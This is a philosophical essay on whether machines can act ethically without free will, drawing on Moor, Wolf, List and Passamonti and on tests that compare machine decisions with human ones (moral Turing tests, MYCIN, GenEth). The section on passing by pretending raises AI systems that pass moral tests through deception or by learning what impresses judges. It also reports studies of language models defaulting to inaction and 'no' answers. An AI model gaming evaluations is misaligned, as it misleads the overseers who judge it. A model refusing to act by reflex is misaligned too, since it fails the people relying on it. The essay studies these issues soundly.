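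In other theories, motive matters. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else, but only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought this conduct accorded with duty but had no moral worth. Aristotle contrasts virtue with skill in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that the products of a craft have their merit in themselves, so it is enough if they turn out well. But an act is just or temperate in the full sense only if the agent knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and does it from a firm and settled character.

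Moor can't easily dismiss these theories, because he said himself that an explicit ethical agent acts *from* ethics and not merely according to it. Winning at chess doesn't depend on this distinction, so the chess reply shows that a machine can select the right act without free will, but not that it can select the act for the right reason. Even so, Aristotle's three conditions concern knowledge, motive and character. A robot that fails to meet them lacks one of those things, and it would take another argument to show that having them requires free will.

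Winning is also not enough to make someone good at chess. A novice who is fed a grandmaster's moves through an earpiece may win every game, but he still can't play. The ethical counterpart is moral deference, which means taking someone else's word for what is right. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons, but that his example of such a system, like many others, would rely on moral deference. He concludes that it would not be responsible for what it did. An aid robot that looked up every rescue in a table written by an ethicist would be like the novice. Samuel's checkers program was less like him, since it calculated its own weights for the features of a position.

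### Does ethics require temptation?

In 2008, the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave a reason to doubt the angel reply. He distinguished ethical reasoning from ethical decision-making. Ethical reasoning is extremely hard, because it involves drawing analogies, deciding whether vague principles apply and resolving conflicts between them, but he thought it was otherwise much like other reasoning. To make an ethical decision, however, an agent must know what it is to face an ethical conflict, which McDermott understood as a clash between self-interest and what ethics prescribes. He described a fanciful scenario in which a program seems to face such a conflict, and argued that even this would not be a real one.

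Suppose the aid robot's designers program it to preserve its battery as well as to save lives, and to give lives far more weight. One night it can reach a stranded family only by running its battery flat. It compares the two numbers and goes. The battery counted against going, but it is hard to see this as temptation, because the battery was just one more item in the calculation and the robot didn't have to give up anything it cared about. If McDermott is right, a robot like this can reason about ethics very well and still never make an ethical decision, and making it more reliably good only takes it further from making one.

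Much of what we admire in people involves no struggle. Imagine two people who each find a wallet full of cash. One spends an unhappy evening thinking about what the money would buy, then returns it. The other returns it at once and never considers keeping it. Aristotle would call the first person self-controlled, for acting against strong bad desires, and the second virtuous, for not having them. He thought virtue was better. If ethical decisions required a conflict with self-interest, people would make fewer of them as their characters improved, and a perfectly good person would make none.

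McDermott could answer that he asks only that the agent *know* what such a conflict is. The woman who returns the wallet at once was probably a greedy child, and she understands why someone else might keep the money, whereas the robot has never wanted anything for itself. This is a better objection, but it's not clear why the knowledge has to come from having been tempted. Doctors can know a good deal about pains they have never felt. The struggle between duty and selfish inclination is central to ethics for creatures with our psychology, but a machine's psychology might be different.

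Kant also thought that a perfectly good being would have no temptations. Its will, which he called a holy will, agrees with the moral law by its own nature, so it makes no sense to tell such a being that it *ought* to do anything. Commands and duties are for beings like us, who might do otherwise. So two of the philosophers who insist most on motive agree with Moor that temptation isn't essential to goodness.

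Neither Kant nor Aristotle would have given the robot much credit, though. Kant thought that a holy will was free, and he rejected attempts to find moral freedom in a mechanism. If our freedom consisted only in being moved by our own ideas, he wrote in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, it would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, which also turns by itself once wound up. Aristotle denied that animals could be temperate, except by analogy, because they don't deliberate or choose. A cash machine isn't honest just because it is never tempted to keep a customer's money. An agent deserves credit for lacking temptation only if something good guides its conduct. A defense of Moor's angels as ethical agents therefore has to explain what guides theirs.

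### Praise for an agent who could not have done wrong

In *Asymmetrical freedom*, Wolf (1980) gave an account of responsibility that seems to suit machines without free will. She argued that an agent who does the wrong thing is responsible only if it could have done otherwise, but that an agent who does the right thing for the right reasons is responsible even if it could not have. For example, we are complimenting somebody when we say that he "couldn't hurt a fly", and it would be odd to reply that he therefore deserves no credit for being gentle.

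The asymmetry follows from a single condition, that the agent could have done otherwise *if there had been good and sufficient reason to*. Suppose a woman helps a stranger because the stranger needs help. There was no good reason to do anything else, so it doesn't count against her that her helping was inevitable, provided she could have acted differently had there been a good reason. Suppose instead that she walks past. There was good reason to stop, so the condition requires that she could have stopped. If her upbringing made this impossible, she is not to blame.

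*Freedom and Reason* compares Wolf with the medieval theologian Anselm. According to the essay, Wolf asks why anyone would want to be able to act for reasons other than the True and the Good. Anselm thought the ability to sin was no part of freedom, since God and the good angels are free but cannot sin.

By Wolf's conditions, the aid robot could earn moral credit for its good decisions but no discredit for its bad ones. If it sends the boats to the nursing home because the residents can't climb the stairs, and could have sent them to the hospital had the hospital needed them more, it seems to meet her condition for praise. But if it sends them to the wrong place because its priorities made any other decision impossible, it doesn't meet her condition for blame.

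On Wolf's view, the woman who helps has all the control that praise requires, so this isn't quite praise without free will. Wolf holds that being free means being determined by the good. If the robot meets Wolf's condition, then it has free will when it acts well, and the assumption that it has none was mistaken. But it may not meet the condition, which includes acting for the right reasons.

Wolf's asymmetry is also controversial. Some critics argue that praiseworthy people do have the ability to do otherwise, in a sense of "ability" that Wolf should accept. A man who "couldn't hurt a fly", for example, is physically able to swat one and knows how. Another critic thinks that Wolf has confused being responsible for an action with acting responsibly, and has given a good account only of acting responsibly. This objection would matter less for the robot, because an agency that wants its boats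 handled reliably cares a great deal about whether the robot acts responsibly and could leave aside whether it deserves praise.

Vilhauer (2015), in *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible*, defends a weaker asymmetry that doesn't depend on Wolf's. He argues that even if praise and blame require the same control, we need better evidence of that control before we blame someone than before we praise her. Thinking it might rain is reason enough to take an umbrella, but not to stop contributing to a well for a village in a drought. How much evidence we need before acting depends on what happens if we are wrong, and blame often hurts people while praise usually benefits them. Vilhauer concludes that seriously harmful blame is justified only if nobody can reasonably doubt that its target acted freely, whereas harmless praise is justified as long as it is reasonable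 to think that the person may have acted freely.

On this view, people who are unsure whether a machine has free will may praise it but should not blame it in ways that seriously harm it. This reasoning depends on harms and benefits to the recipient, so it applies little to a machine that nothing can harm or benefit. Wolf also had in mind a kind of credit that nobody gives to a building, while much of the praise that people give to machines is only grading in Smart's sense, like the praise that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out we often give to buildings and works of art.

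### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot act for the right reasons. They were writing about autonomous weapons, which would choose their own targets. Philosophers disagree about what it is to act for a reason. On one account, a belief and a desire must together cause the action. On another, the agent must take some consideration to count in favour of the action, which requires having a belief-like attitude towards that consideration, or at least being struck by it as important. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that a machine has neither kind of attitude. If so, it cannot act for any reasons, and therefore cannot act for the right ones.

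They use two imaginary soldiers to show why reasons for acting should matter even to people who care mainly about results. One is a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. The other is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. Both obey the laws of war perfectly and kill only legitimate targets. Most of us would still object to sending them, and since their conduct is faultless, the objection seems to be about their reasons. Autonomous weapons would be like the sociopath, since moral considerations wouldn't move them either.

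The racist is a poor model for a machine because his hatred is what disturbs us, and a machine without attitudes doesn't hate anybody. The sociopath is a closer model, but it is hard to imagine him with a gun and believe he will never misuse it, and this suspicion may explain some of our unease. We would worry less about a machine that had behaved well in thousands of varied tests. The objection would still have some force for people who think that a person facing death is owed a decision by someone who grasps what is at stake.

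Even proponents of the objection don't treat it as decisive. They say it counts against using autonomous weapons, but that other considerations could outweigh it, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because it would choose whom to kill and do so without the right reasons. Such a landmine might still be a moral improvement overall, since ordinary landmines kill anyone who steps on them.

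The best reply is to question whether a machine must lack the relevant attitudes. Gudmunsen argues that beliefs and intentions are functional states, meaning that an internal state counts as a belief because of how it guides the agent's behaviour. Many philosophers already use this view to explain how a company or government can intend something. Suppose the aid robot has an internal state that tracks whether residents can climb stairs, and that this state leads it to send the boats to the nursing home tonight but would have led it to send them elsewhere if the residents had been able to walk. On the functional view, that is a large part of what it is to act *because* the residents can't climb stairs.

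To act ethically, the robot would need more than an internal state that affects what it does, since a thermostat has that too. It would have to connect the stairs with drowning, drowning with harm, and harm to these people with harm to others, and apply those connections in situations its designers never thought of. A functionalist can require all of this without requiring free will.

Jen Semler, a philosopher at Cornell Tech, says in the podcast interview *Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (2026) that machine ethics aims at systems that do something because it is right and don't merely conform to what is right. She thinks this takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, but not consciousness. She imagines a "philosophical zombie", a being exactly like a human except that it experiences nothing. She counts it as a moral agent because it could pick out the morally relevant features of a situation,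 weigh them and decide. She doesn't think any existing AI system is close to being a moral agent, but she thinks researchers could look for evidence by probing a system's internal representations and testing whether it reasons about morality consistently.

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker kinds of ethical agent are not agents at all. He accepts that there could be moral machines, but they would have to be full moral agents, not things that only model moral behaviour. If he is right, the aid robot is either a tool that people use in morally serious situations or a moral agent like us.

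If Purves and his co-authors are right, today's machines lack belief, desire or some similar attitude, rather than free will. A person in a deterministic world can still visit her sick father because he is lonely, and that remains her reason even if physicists discover that she was always going to visit. Someone who thinks that robots can't act ethically because they lack free will must explain what freedom adds once an agent recognises the right reasons and acts on them.

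### Whose values are they?

One answer is that free will makes the agent's reasons its own. The robot may respond to the residents' needs, but only because somebody built it to. Pereboom's cases of neuroscientists who manipulate a man into committing murder already raised this worry about blame. The philosopher Alfred Mele devised an example closer to a machine's situation, because nobody interferes with the agent after he comes into existence. A goddess, Diana, lives in a deterministic universe and knows all its laws and its complete present state. She wants a certain event to happen thirty years later, so she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in exactly the way that will lead the resulting man, Ernie, to bring it about. Ernie grows up normally, is sane and reflective, and acts on values he has thought about and endorses.

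Many people feel that Ernie isn't responsible for what Diana planned. The next step is to compare him with anyone else in a deterministic universe. A goddess produced his zygote and blind causes produced the others, but none of these people had any control over their origins. If Ernie isn't responsible, it seems that nobody in that universe is. Compatibilists can argue in the other direction that ordinary people in a deterministic universe can be responsible, that Ernie doesn't differ from them in any way that matters, and that he is therefore responsible too.

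A designed robot is in some ways worse off than Ernie, because Ernie had a childhood. Gudmunsen thinks that a moral agent must be both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons, and that designed systems generally fail to be autonomous. Designers can build in responses to moral reasons, but then the responses belong to the designers. He allows that some special kinds of design might avoid this problem, but argues that the most promising route is to let artificial agents evolve, as humans did, in the computer environments that artificial life researchers study.

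Evolution might not help, because somebody still has to create the environment and decide what survives in it. If a programmer deletes every creature that doesn't share its food, the survivors' generosity looks like something she designed. Evolution does remove the detailed plan, though. Diana knew what Ernie would do, whereas the programmer may not know which creatures will emerge or what they will do. The same is true to some extent of a neural network, whose developers choose the training data and goal but don't write its priorities line by line. Perhaps this is enough to separate these machines from Ernie. If so, what mattered about Ernie was that someone intended his particular action, and a company that builds an aid robot doesn't usually intend any particular rescue either.

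These cases are mostly about wrongdoing, and the intuition seems weaker when the agent does something good. Suppose Diana made Ernie so that thirty years later he would run into a burning house and save a child. He runs in because he can hear the child screaming. We might want to thank Diana as well, but it would be strange to tell the child's parents that Ernie had not acted well. Wolf's asymmetry predicts this. Someone who denies that Ernie deserves *credit* can still agree that he did the right thing for the right reason. So a machine may be able to act ethically even if having a designer keeps it from deserving anything.

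### Could a machine have free will after all?

So far we have assumed that the robot lacks free will. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) argues that this assumption could be false of some machines. He says that anything has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals based on intentional states such as beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have alternative courses of action to choose from. And its intentional states must control what it does, in the sense that they are the causes that make the difference to its actions.

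List points out that judges already draw distinctions like these. They attribute a planned crime to the criminal's free will, but not the harm somebody does while sleepwalking. They don't ask whether the criminal broke the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed his character, since nobody could pass such a test. List rejects both requirements, so he opposes the argument from design. On his account, a machine could meet all three conditions even if people had fixed its entire history.

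List thinks that free will requires alternatives. Martin Luther is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the authorities told him to withdraw his criticisms of the Church, and some philosophers treat this as a free act by someone who had no alternative. List thinks that Luther could have withdrawn his criticisms, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. List doesn't expect a free machine to run on an indeterministic algorithm, so the alternatives he requires must be compatible with a deterministic one.

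List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to see it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. This extends Dennett's intentional stance, which Moor also used. List prefers to treat a good explanation as evidence that the system really has these capacities, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. If we can explain the aid robot's behaviour much better by describing it as weighing two destinations than by describing its circuits, we have a reason to think it really has a choice.

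In 2025 the philosopher Frank Martela argued that some AI systems already have functional free will, meaning that we can't make sense of what they do without supposing that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. One of his examples was Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the computer game Minecraft, setting itself goals and revising its plans when they fail. He doesn't claim that Voyager is conscious or that its intentions interrupt the physical chain of causes.

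If List and Martela were right, many machines would count as free. They would no longer fall short of Moor's full ethical agents for lack of free will, although full agents must also be conscious. But it's doubtful that an agent deserves praise or blame just because it can choose between routes in Minecraft. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that List conflates functional autonomy with responsibility. Other critics argue that an agent without conscious experience would not have determinate beliefs and desires, and so could never settle on a choice.

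List can reply that courts hold people responsible on the basis of much the same three capacities. But courts also look for an understanding of right and wrong, and a machine could pursue its goals very flexibly without that understanding. His conditions are best seen as describing a fairly rich kind of choice, which some machines may have. Compatibilists and their opponents disagree about whether that kind of choice makes an agent blameworthy, and the success of an explanation won't settle the disagreement. To learn how good the machine was at ethics, we would still have to examine its decisions and the reasons for them.

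### The argument from the halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, tries to rule out moral machines without relying on free will. He argues from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no computer program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish or run forever.

If such a checking program existed, we could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. If the checker's answer is yes, the contrary program runs for ever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker's answer says it will do. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

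Passamonti applies this to a military drone that has learned from data that it should destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. The drone has locked on to an enemy base when a group of civilians gathers beside it. It must work out whether to abort, and whatever it does must be consistent with all three commitments. If the calculation never ends, the drone carries out its existing plan and strikes the base without having decided to. Passamonti says that, because of Turing's theorem, no "Moral Checking Machine" could guarantee in advance that the drone will reach a decision. He thinks that a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and within the time available, so a machine of this kind isn't one.

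But Turing proved only that no single checker works for all programs. People can often prove that a particular program will finish, and engineers can write programs that are guaranteed to finish. Samuel's checkers program, for instance, looked only a few moves ahead. The drone's designers could have it abort if it had not reached an answer within two seconds. Most neural networks don't need a time limit, because they perform a fixed number of calculations for each output. Passamonti directs his argument at machines that learn their principles from data and leaves open how far it applies to machines that follow hand-written rules, but Turing's theorem applies to both.

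One could object that a drone that aborts when its time runs out has only fallen back on a default, not made a moral decision, and sometimes that would be true. But people adopt the same sort of policy, and a commander who decides in advance to call off any strike she is unsure about seems to have made a rather good moral decision.

Moor noted in 1979 that limits of this kind seem to apply to humans as well. No one has a method for determining, for every possible program, whether it will finish. In 2009 he made a related point about ethics. Even if no algorithm tells us exactly what to do in every situation, we manage to act ethically, and he saw no reason why a robot couldn't use a procedure equivalent to ours. Computers often find acceptable answers to problems when no algorithm will find the best one, and both people and robots can be competent without being perfect.

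Passamonti assumes without argument that a human operator in the drone's position would always decide, if only to continue with the strike. But an operator who sees civilians running towards the target may freeze, or call a superior who doesn't pick up, and the missile will arrive before anyone decides.

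## What does comparing a machine's decisions with human ones show?

If human operators can freeze too, a machine is best compared with the people who would otherwise do its job. An agency could ask someone to judge the aid robot's decisions from last year's floods alongside those that relief officials made in similar floods. This would be the first of Moor's two kinds of evidence, the decision record. To use it, the agency has to decide who should judge and how well the robot must do before the result means anything.

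### Two versions of the moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the game to ethics in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). In their moral Turing test, the judge may talk only about morality. People who disagree about what makes actions right can still run the test, because the judge doesn't need a moral theory to compare two sets of answers.

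A Moral Turing Test based on conversation measures how well a machine talks about morality, not how it acts. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, give the example of someone typing at a laptop who can correctly say that it was good of one man to help another, but who may never help anybody himself. To test actions instead, Allen, Varner and Zinser considered showing the judge descriptions of what a person and a machine had done, with identifying details removed. But the judge might then recognise the machine because it had behaved better. For example, people sending out rescue boats in a disaster might favour their relatives' streets. A robot that showed no such favouritism might stand out, and it would fail the test for that reason.

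Their comparative moral Turing test avoids this by showing the judge pairs of descriptions, one of a human's conduct and one of a machine's, and asking which of the two acted less morally. The machine passes unless judges pick it significantly more often than they pick the human. Under this test, a machine that stands out for its goodness passes easily.

Thomas and Hussain still object that a description of an action can't guarantee that the agent would perform it in a real situation. They are right about descriptions of a machine's stated choices in an imaginary dilemma. The objection is weaker when the descriptions report real conduct, since courts and employers also rely on accounts of what somebody did. I worry more about what the person writing the descriptions leaves out. To disguise the robot, she would have to omit that it worked for forty hours without sleep. She might also omit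 that it never spoke to the people at the nursing home before leaving them there until morning, a detail that could matter a good deal.

In *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), like McDermott, reserve genuine ethical decision-making for agents who can sometimes choose self-interest over morality. They say a robot can pass the test without this freedom, but it needs a representation of what acting freely means. They base this representation on the logician Arthur Prior's picture of time as a branching tree, in which the present situation leads to several possible futures. The robot evaluates the courses of events that run through these futures. A deterministic program can do all of this, so a pass is evidence of choice only in the weak sense.

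Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also think that matching humans is too low a standard, because it would allow a robot to be as fallible as we are. They take the comparative test to be about which agent is unfailingly more moral. The pass rule requires much less, since a machine can satisfy it while behaving worse than its human counterpart in more than half of the pairs.

### How many pairs does it take?

Suppose the agency shows its judges 100 pairs. If the robot and the officials are equally good, the judges should pick the robot as less moral about 50 times. Testers commonly call a result significant if luck alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Only high counts matter here, since a robot that judges rarely pick is no cause for concern. An equally good robot would get 59 or more picks about 4.4% of the time and 58 or more about 6.7% of the time, so a robot fails if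 it gets at least 59 picks.

With 1,000 pairs, the robot fails if judges pick it as the worse one at least 527 times. If they pick it at the same rate as before, 57%, they will pick it 570 times and it will fail, although its conduct is no worse than in the shorter test. With only ten pairs the threshold is nine, so a robot that judges considered worse than the human in eight of them would pass. A manufacturer who wants a pass therefore has a reason to keep the test short.

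A pass means only that the testers didn't detect a difference, which is much weaker than evidence that there isn't one. If judges would pick the robot 57% of the time in the long run, a test with 100 pairs would detect this only about 38% of the time. Medical researchers who want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one have the same problem, and they reverse the burden of proof. The agency could decide in advance to tolerate a robot that judges pick up to 55% of the time, then demand evidence that the true rate is lower. At the same 5% level, the robot would pass only if judges picked it no more than 46 times in 100, or 523 times in 1,000, so a small test would be hard to pass, which seems right.

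All these figures are calculated as if the pairs were independent. If ten judges each look at the same ten floods, the testers have a hundred picks but only ten of the robot's decisions, so one odd decision can count ten times.

The pass rule also counts a grave error the same as a small one. A robot could do slightly better than the officials in 990 floods and send every boat to an empty warehouse in the other ten. Judges would pick it as less moral only ten times in 1,000, which is an excellent score. The agency should therefore count grave errors separately, but this would take many decisions. Even if the robot made no grave errors in 1,000 decisions, the agency could only be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 330. Officials make grave errors too, so the agency should compare their rate with the robot's. But every copy of the robot might make the same error on the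 same night, which is less likely with officials because they tend to make different mistakes.

### The blinded trial of MYCIN

Medical researchers ran a comparison of this kind two decades before Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed theirs, though the decisions were mostly not moral ones. This was the later study of MYCIN, on meningitis, which Victor Yu and colleagues reported in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). They took the records of ten patients and collected ten treatment plans for each: one from MYCIN, five from Stanford's specialists in infectious diseases, one each from a fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from elsewhere then judged whether each plan was acceptable, without knowing who had prescribed it.

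So each prescriber received 80 ratings. The judges accepted MYCIN's plan in 52 of its ratings, or 65%. The five Stanford specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so we can't conclude that it was better, only that it did about as well as the specialists on these ten patients.

MYCIN's 65% would look poor on its own, but experts rejected even more of what other experts prescribed. This is the best argument for comparing machines with people when the standards are unclear. The student's low score shows that the judges could tell good prescribing from bad. If everyone had scored 60%, the trial would have shown very little about MYCIN. A comparative moral Turing test should therefore include someone likely to score poorly, perhaps an official whose decisions everybody regretted.

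Yu and colleagues also looked for one especially dangerous error, leaving a treatable infection without an effective drug. MYCIN never made this error, but ten patients are far too few to show that it would be rare.

### Comparing a program with ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a higher standard for machines than ordinary human behaviour. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns ethical principles from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases, and a test comparing its answers with ethicists' answers.

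The ethicist gives the program a dilemma between two actions and says which is preferable. The program represents each action as a list of whole numbers, one for each duty at stake, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. In one dilemma, a car can take control from its driver or leave her alone. If she keeps drifting out of her lane on a clear road, taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting her autonomy, and leaving her alone scores −1 and 1. The ethicist prefers taking control, so the program subtracts the scores for leaving her alone from those for taking control and stores the differences, 2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy. If she instead moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, the two actions differ only in how far they respect her autonomy, so the car should leave her alone.

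The program then searches for a rule that fits all the verdicts so far. It starts with a rule that counts every action as preferable to every other. Then it raises the minimum difference the rule requires on each duty until the rule no longer approves any wrong answers. If this also excludes a right answer, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. When two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to find a further duty, or a finer scale for an existing one, that distinguishes the cases.

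The program learned a five-clause rule from six driving cases. An action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane, preventing a collision, or preventing imminent harm to people. It is also preferable if it does better at keeping to the speed limit and not much worse at preventing harm, so the car should restrain a reckless speeder but not a driver rushing a passenger to hospital. The fifth clause makes an action preferable if it does not do much worse on any of four duties, including respect for the driver's autonomy.

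To test the program, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's. All five gave the same answer as the program on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. Their answers differed from the program's most often on whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment.

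This evidence is weaker than the 88% figure makes it seem. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the score is 95 out of 112, or about 85%, and the other four ranged from 75% to 89%. About 60% of the questions, including six of the eight on driving, were also cases from which the program had learned its rules. The program was bound to repeat the verdicts it had learned, so agreement on those questions shows that other ethicists share the original verdicts, but not how well the program handles new cases.

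The five clauses get a simple driving case wrong. Suppose a child runs into the road, and the car can either stay in its lane and hit her or swerve into an empty lane. Staying is preferable under the first clause because it does better at keeping in lane, but swerving is preferable under the second because it does better at preventing a collision, so the rule ranks each action above the other. The Andersons acknowledge that a principle learned from so few cases won't cover everything and that more cases would refine it. But the test didn't include a choice like this one, so the 88% result doesn't reflect this problem.

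People also supplied the numbers. An ethicist had already noticed that the driver's autonomy was at stake and decided how much, so the program only had to do the weighing. The aid robot would have to work out from a muddled radio report that the residents can't climb stairs. The Andersons thought they could raise the agreement by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That would help if the ethicists had misunderstood something, but it would also make the test less like the situation a robot would face in a flood.

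### Can a machine pass by pretending?

In Turing's paper, the judge asks the respondent to add 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the respondent answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing expected that a machine would have to make mistakes like this deliberately to pass as human. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) think that a test of morality shouldn't rely on imitation at all, even when judges look at actions. They argue that a machine might pass through deception or inadequate reasoning, and that imitating people might make it perform worse than it could.

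The last complaint is strong against the original moral Turing test, where a machine can fail by being too good. Something like this may already have happened. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that people could identify a language model's moral evaluations, possibly because they seemed better than the human ones. The complaint is weak against the comparative version, where a machine gains nothing by copying human faults unless the judges like them.

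Deception threatens both versions. An employee who behaves perfectly during her probation may only want the job, and her record looks the same as an honest colleague's until the probation ends. A machine can cause the same problem without intending to deceive anyone. If its developers trained it to produce whatever judges approved of, it may have learned what impresses judges, which matches good conduct only in what the judges can observe.

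Arnold and Scheutz would replace the test with verification. Designers would build the system so that its decisions follow from explicit norms and anyone responsible can inspect how it reaches them. GenEth's rules come close to this, and anyone who reads the five driving clauses can find the case of the child in the road without running a trial. Such inspection is much harder with neural networks, whose developers never write down the norms. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson similarly objects that it is difficult to see how anyone could guarantee ethical behaviour from black-box systems trained on unvetted data.

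Comparison with human decisions is still needed after verification. If engineers prove that the robot always follows the norm "reach the greatest number of people first", they have also proved that it will reliably abandon small nursing homes. Somebody still has to judge whether the norm is good, and one way is to compare the decisions it leads to with those of thoughtful people.

Bohn (2024) defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, arguing that it is a good *sufficient* test of whether an artificial intelligence acts morally. On this view, a machine that fails might still act morally, so a machine that fails because it is too good to seem human is no counterexample. Diane Proudfoot replied the same year in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*, and Bohn responded in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

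How much a machine could prove by passing such a test depends on what kind of test it is, and philosophers disagree about that even for Turing's original. According to *The Turing Test* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, behaviourists think that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. Moor argued in 1976 that success in Turing's imitation game is inductive evidence about what is going on in the machine. Proudfoot proposed in 2013 that a machine thinks if people who play the game with it react to it as if it thinks, so whether it thinks depends partly on us.

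The same account of ethics would be hard to accept. If judges failed to notice that the robot always left the poorest district until last, their approval wouldn't make this fair. Some philosophers hold that moral facts depend on our responses, but they usually mean the responses of someone impartial who knows all the relevant facts, and the agency's judges won't meet that standard. Moor's view is easier to apply to ethics, because it treats a pass as evidence in the machine's favour that later evidence can outweigh. On that view, Bohn's claim is too strong if "sufficient" means that a pass settles the matter, since a machine could pass while deciding for bad reasons. It's more plausible if he means that a pass gives us as much reason to trust the machine as we usually have to trust each other.

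### Which humans set the standard?

The three comparisons described so far used different people as the standard. Allen, Varner and Zinser would compare the machine with an ordinary human agent, the MYCIN trial used specialists, and the Andersons used ethicists. A fourth option is to ask a crowd. Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected a large set of moral dilemmas with crowdsourced answers and trained a program called Delphi on them. Discover Magazine reported the result under the headline *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 Per Cent of Moral Dilemmas*.

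We can learn little about how often a program is right from the fact that it agrees with people on, say, 90% of moral dilemmas. Suppose that each dilemma has two possible answers and that the crowd also gets 90% of them right. The program gets every dilemma right if it disagrees with the crowd exactly where the crowd is wrong, but only 80% right if it disagrees only where the crowd is right, because it then repeats all of the crowd's mistakes and adds an equal number of its own. A program that agreed with the crowd on every dilemma would also repeat all of the crowd's mistakes.

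A machine that condemned slavery in Virginia in 1800 would have scored badly when compared with local landowners. Nobody knows which of our moral views will look as bad in two centuries, and a machine with better views than ours would seem to be making errors. Ethicists may do better than crowds, but they belong to the same society. Susan Leigh Anderson said in the 2021 interview that "we are not ideal beings" and that designers should aim higher than modelling human behaviour. But her program learned from human verdicts, so it can improve on those verdicts only by being more consistent.

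People also disagree with each other, so there is no single human standard. The Andersons answer that ethicists agree about many particular cases, especially about how machines should treat people, and that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists disagree. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that not acting is also a moral decision. If self-driving cars would prevent many accidents, people would die if the cars were kept off the road until philosophers agreed about every possible crash. An aid robot that stayed in the harbour whenever ethicists disagreed would leave people stranded on their roofs. It could hand the decision to an official, but only if one was awake and had time to read the reports.

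Testers can make some use of the disagreement. If experienced officials split 60 to 40 over whether the hospital or the nursing home should come first, a robot that chooses either has done what a reasonable official might do. If 98 out of 100 choose the nursing home and the robot chooses the hospital, testers should find out why. This treats near-unanimity as a sign that people are right, which it probably usually is, but people can also agree because they share a bias.

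One such bias favours inaction. People tend to judge harm they cause by acting more severely than equal harm they allow by not acting, which psychologists call omission bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested whether language models have it too. In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 people in the United States. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In others, which set a moral rule against the greater benefit of breaking it, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did.

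It's debatable whether this is a fault. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, and on their view the people might have been too ready to act. The comparison shows that models and people differ, but deciding which of them should change takes a moral argument.

### Do the verdicts survive rewording?

The same paper also found that most of the models, unlike the people, leaned towards "no" however the question was worded, which is harder to defend. In a study with 474 people, Cheung, Maier and Lieder varied the wording so that the same course of action was sometimes the "yes" answer and sometimes the "no" answer.

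Suppose the relief agency consults a language model with this bias while its boats are on their way to the hospital. An official asks whether they should turn round and go to the nursing home, and the model answers no. A colleague asks whether they should carry on to the hospital, and the model again answers no. The boats can't follow both answers, and neither a utilitarian nor someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die has reason to accept them, because no moral theory makes the right destination depend on how an official phrases her question.

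A third study, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas that the researchers adapted from Reddit posts. In a fourth, they compared models before and after the further training that turns a text-predicting program into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably come from this training. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones, but an agency could still use the method to test a new model in an afternoon.

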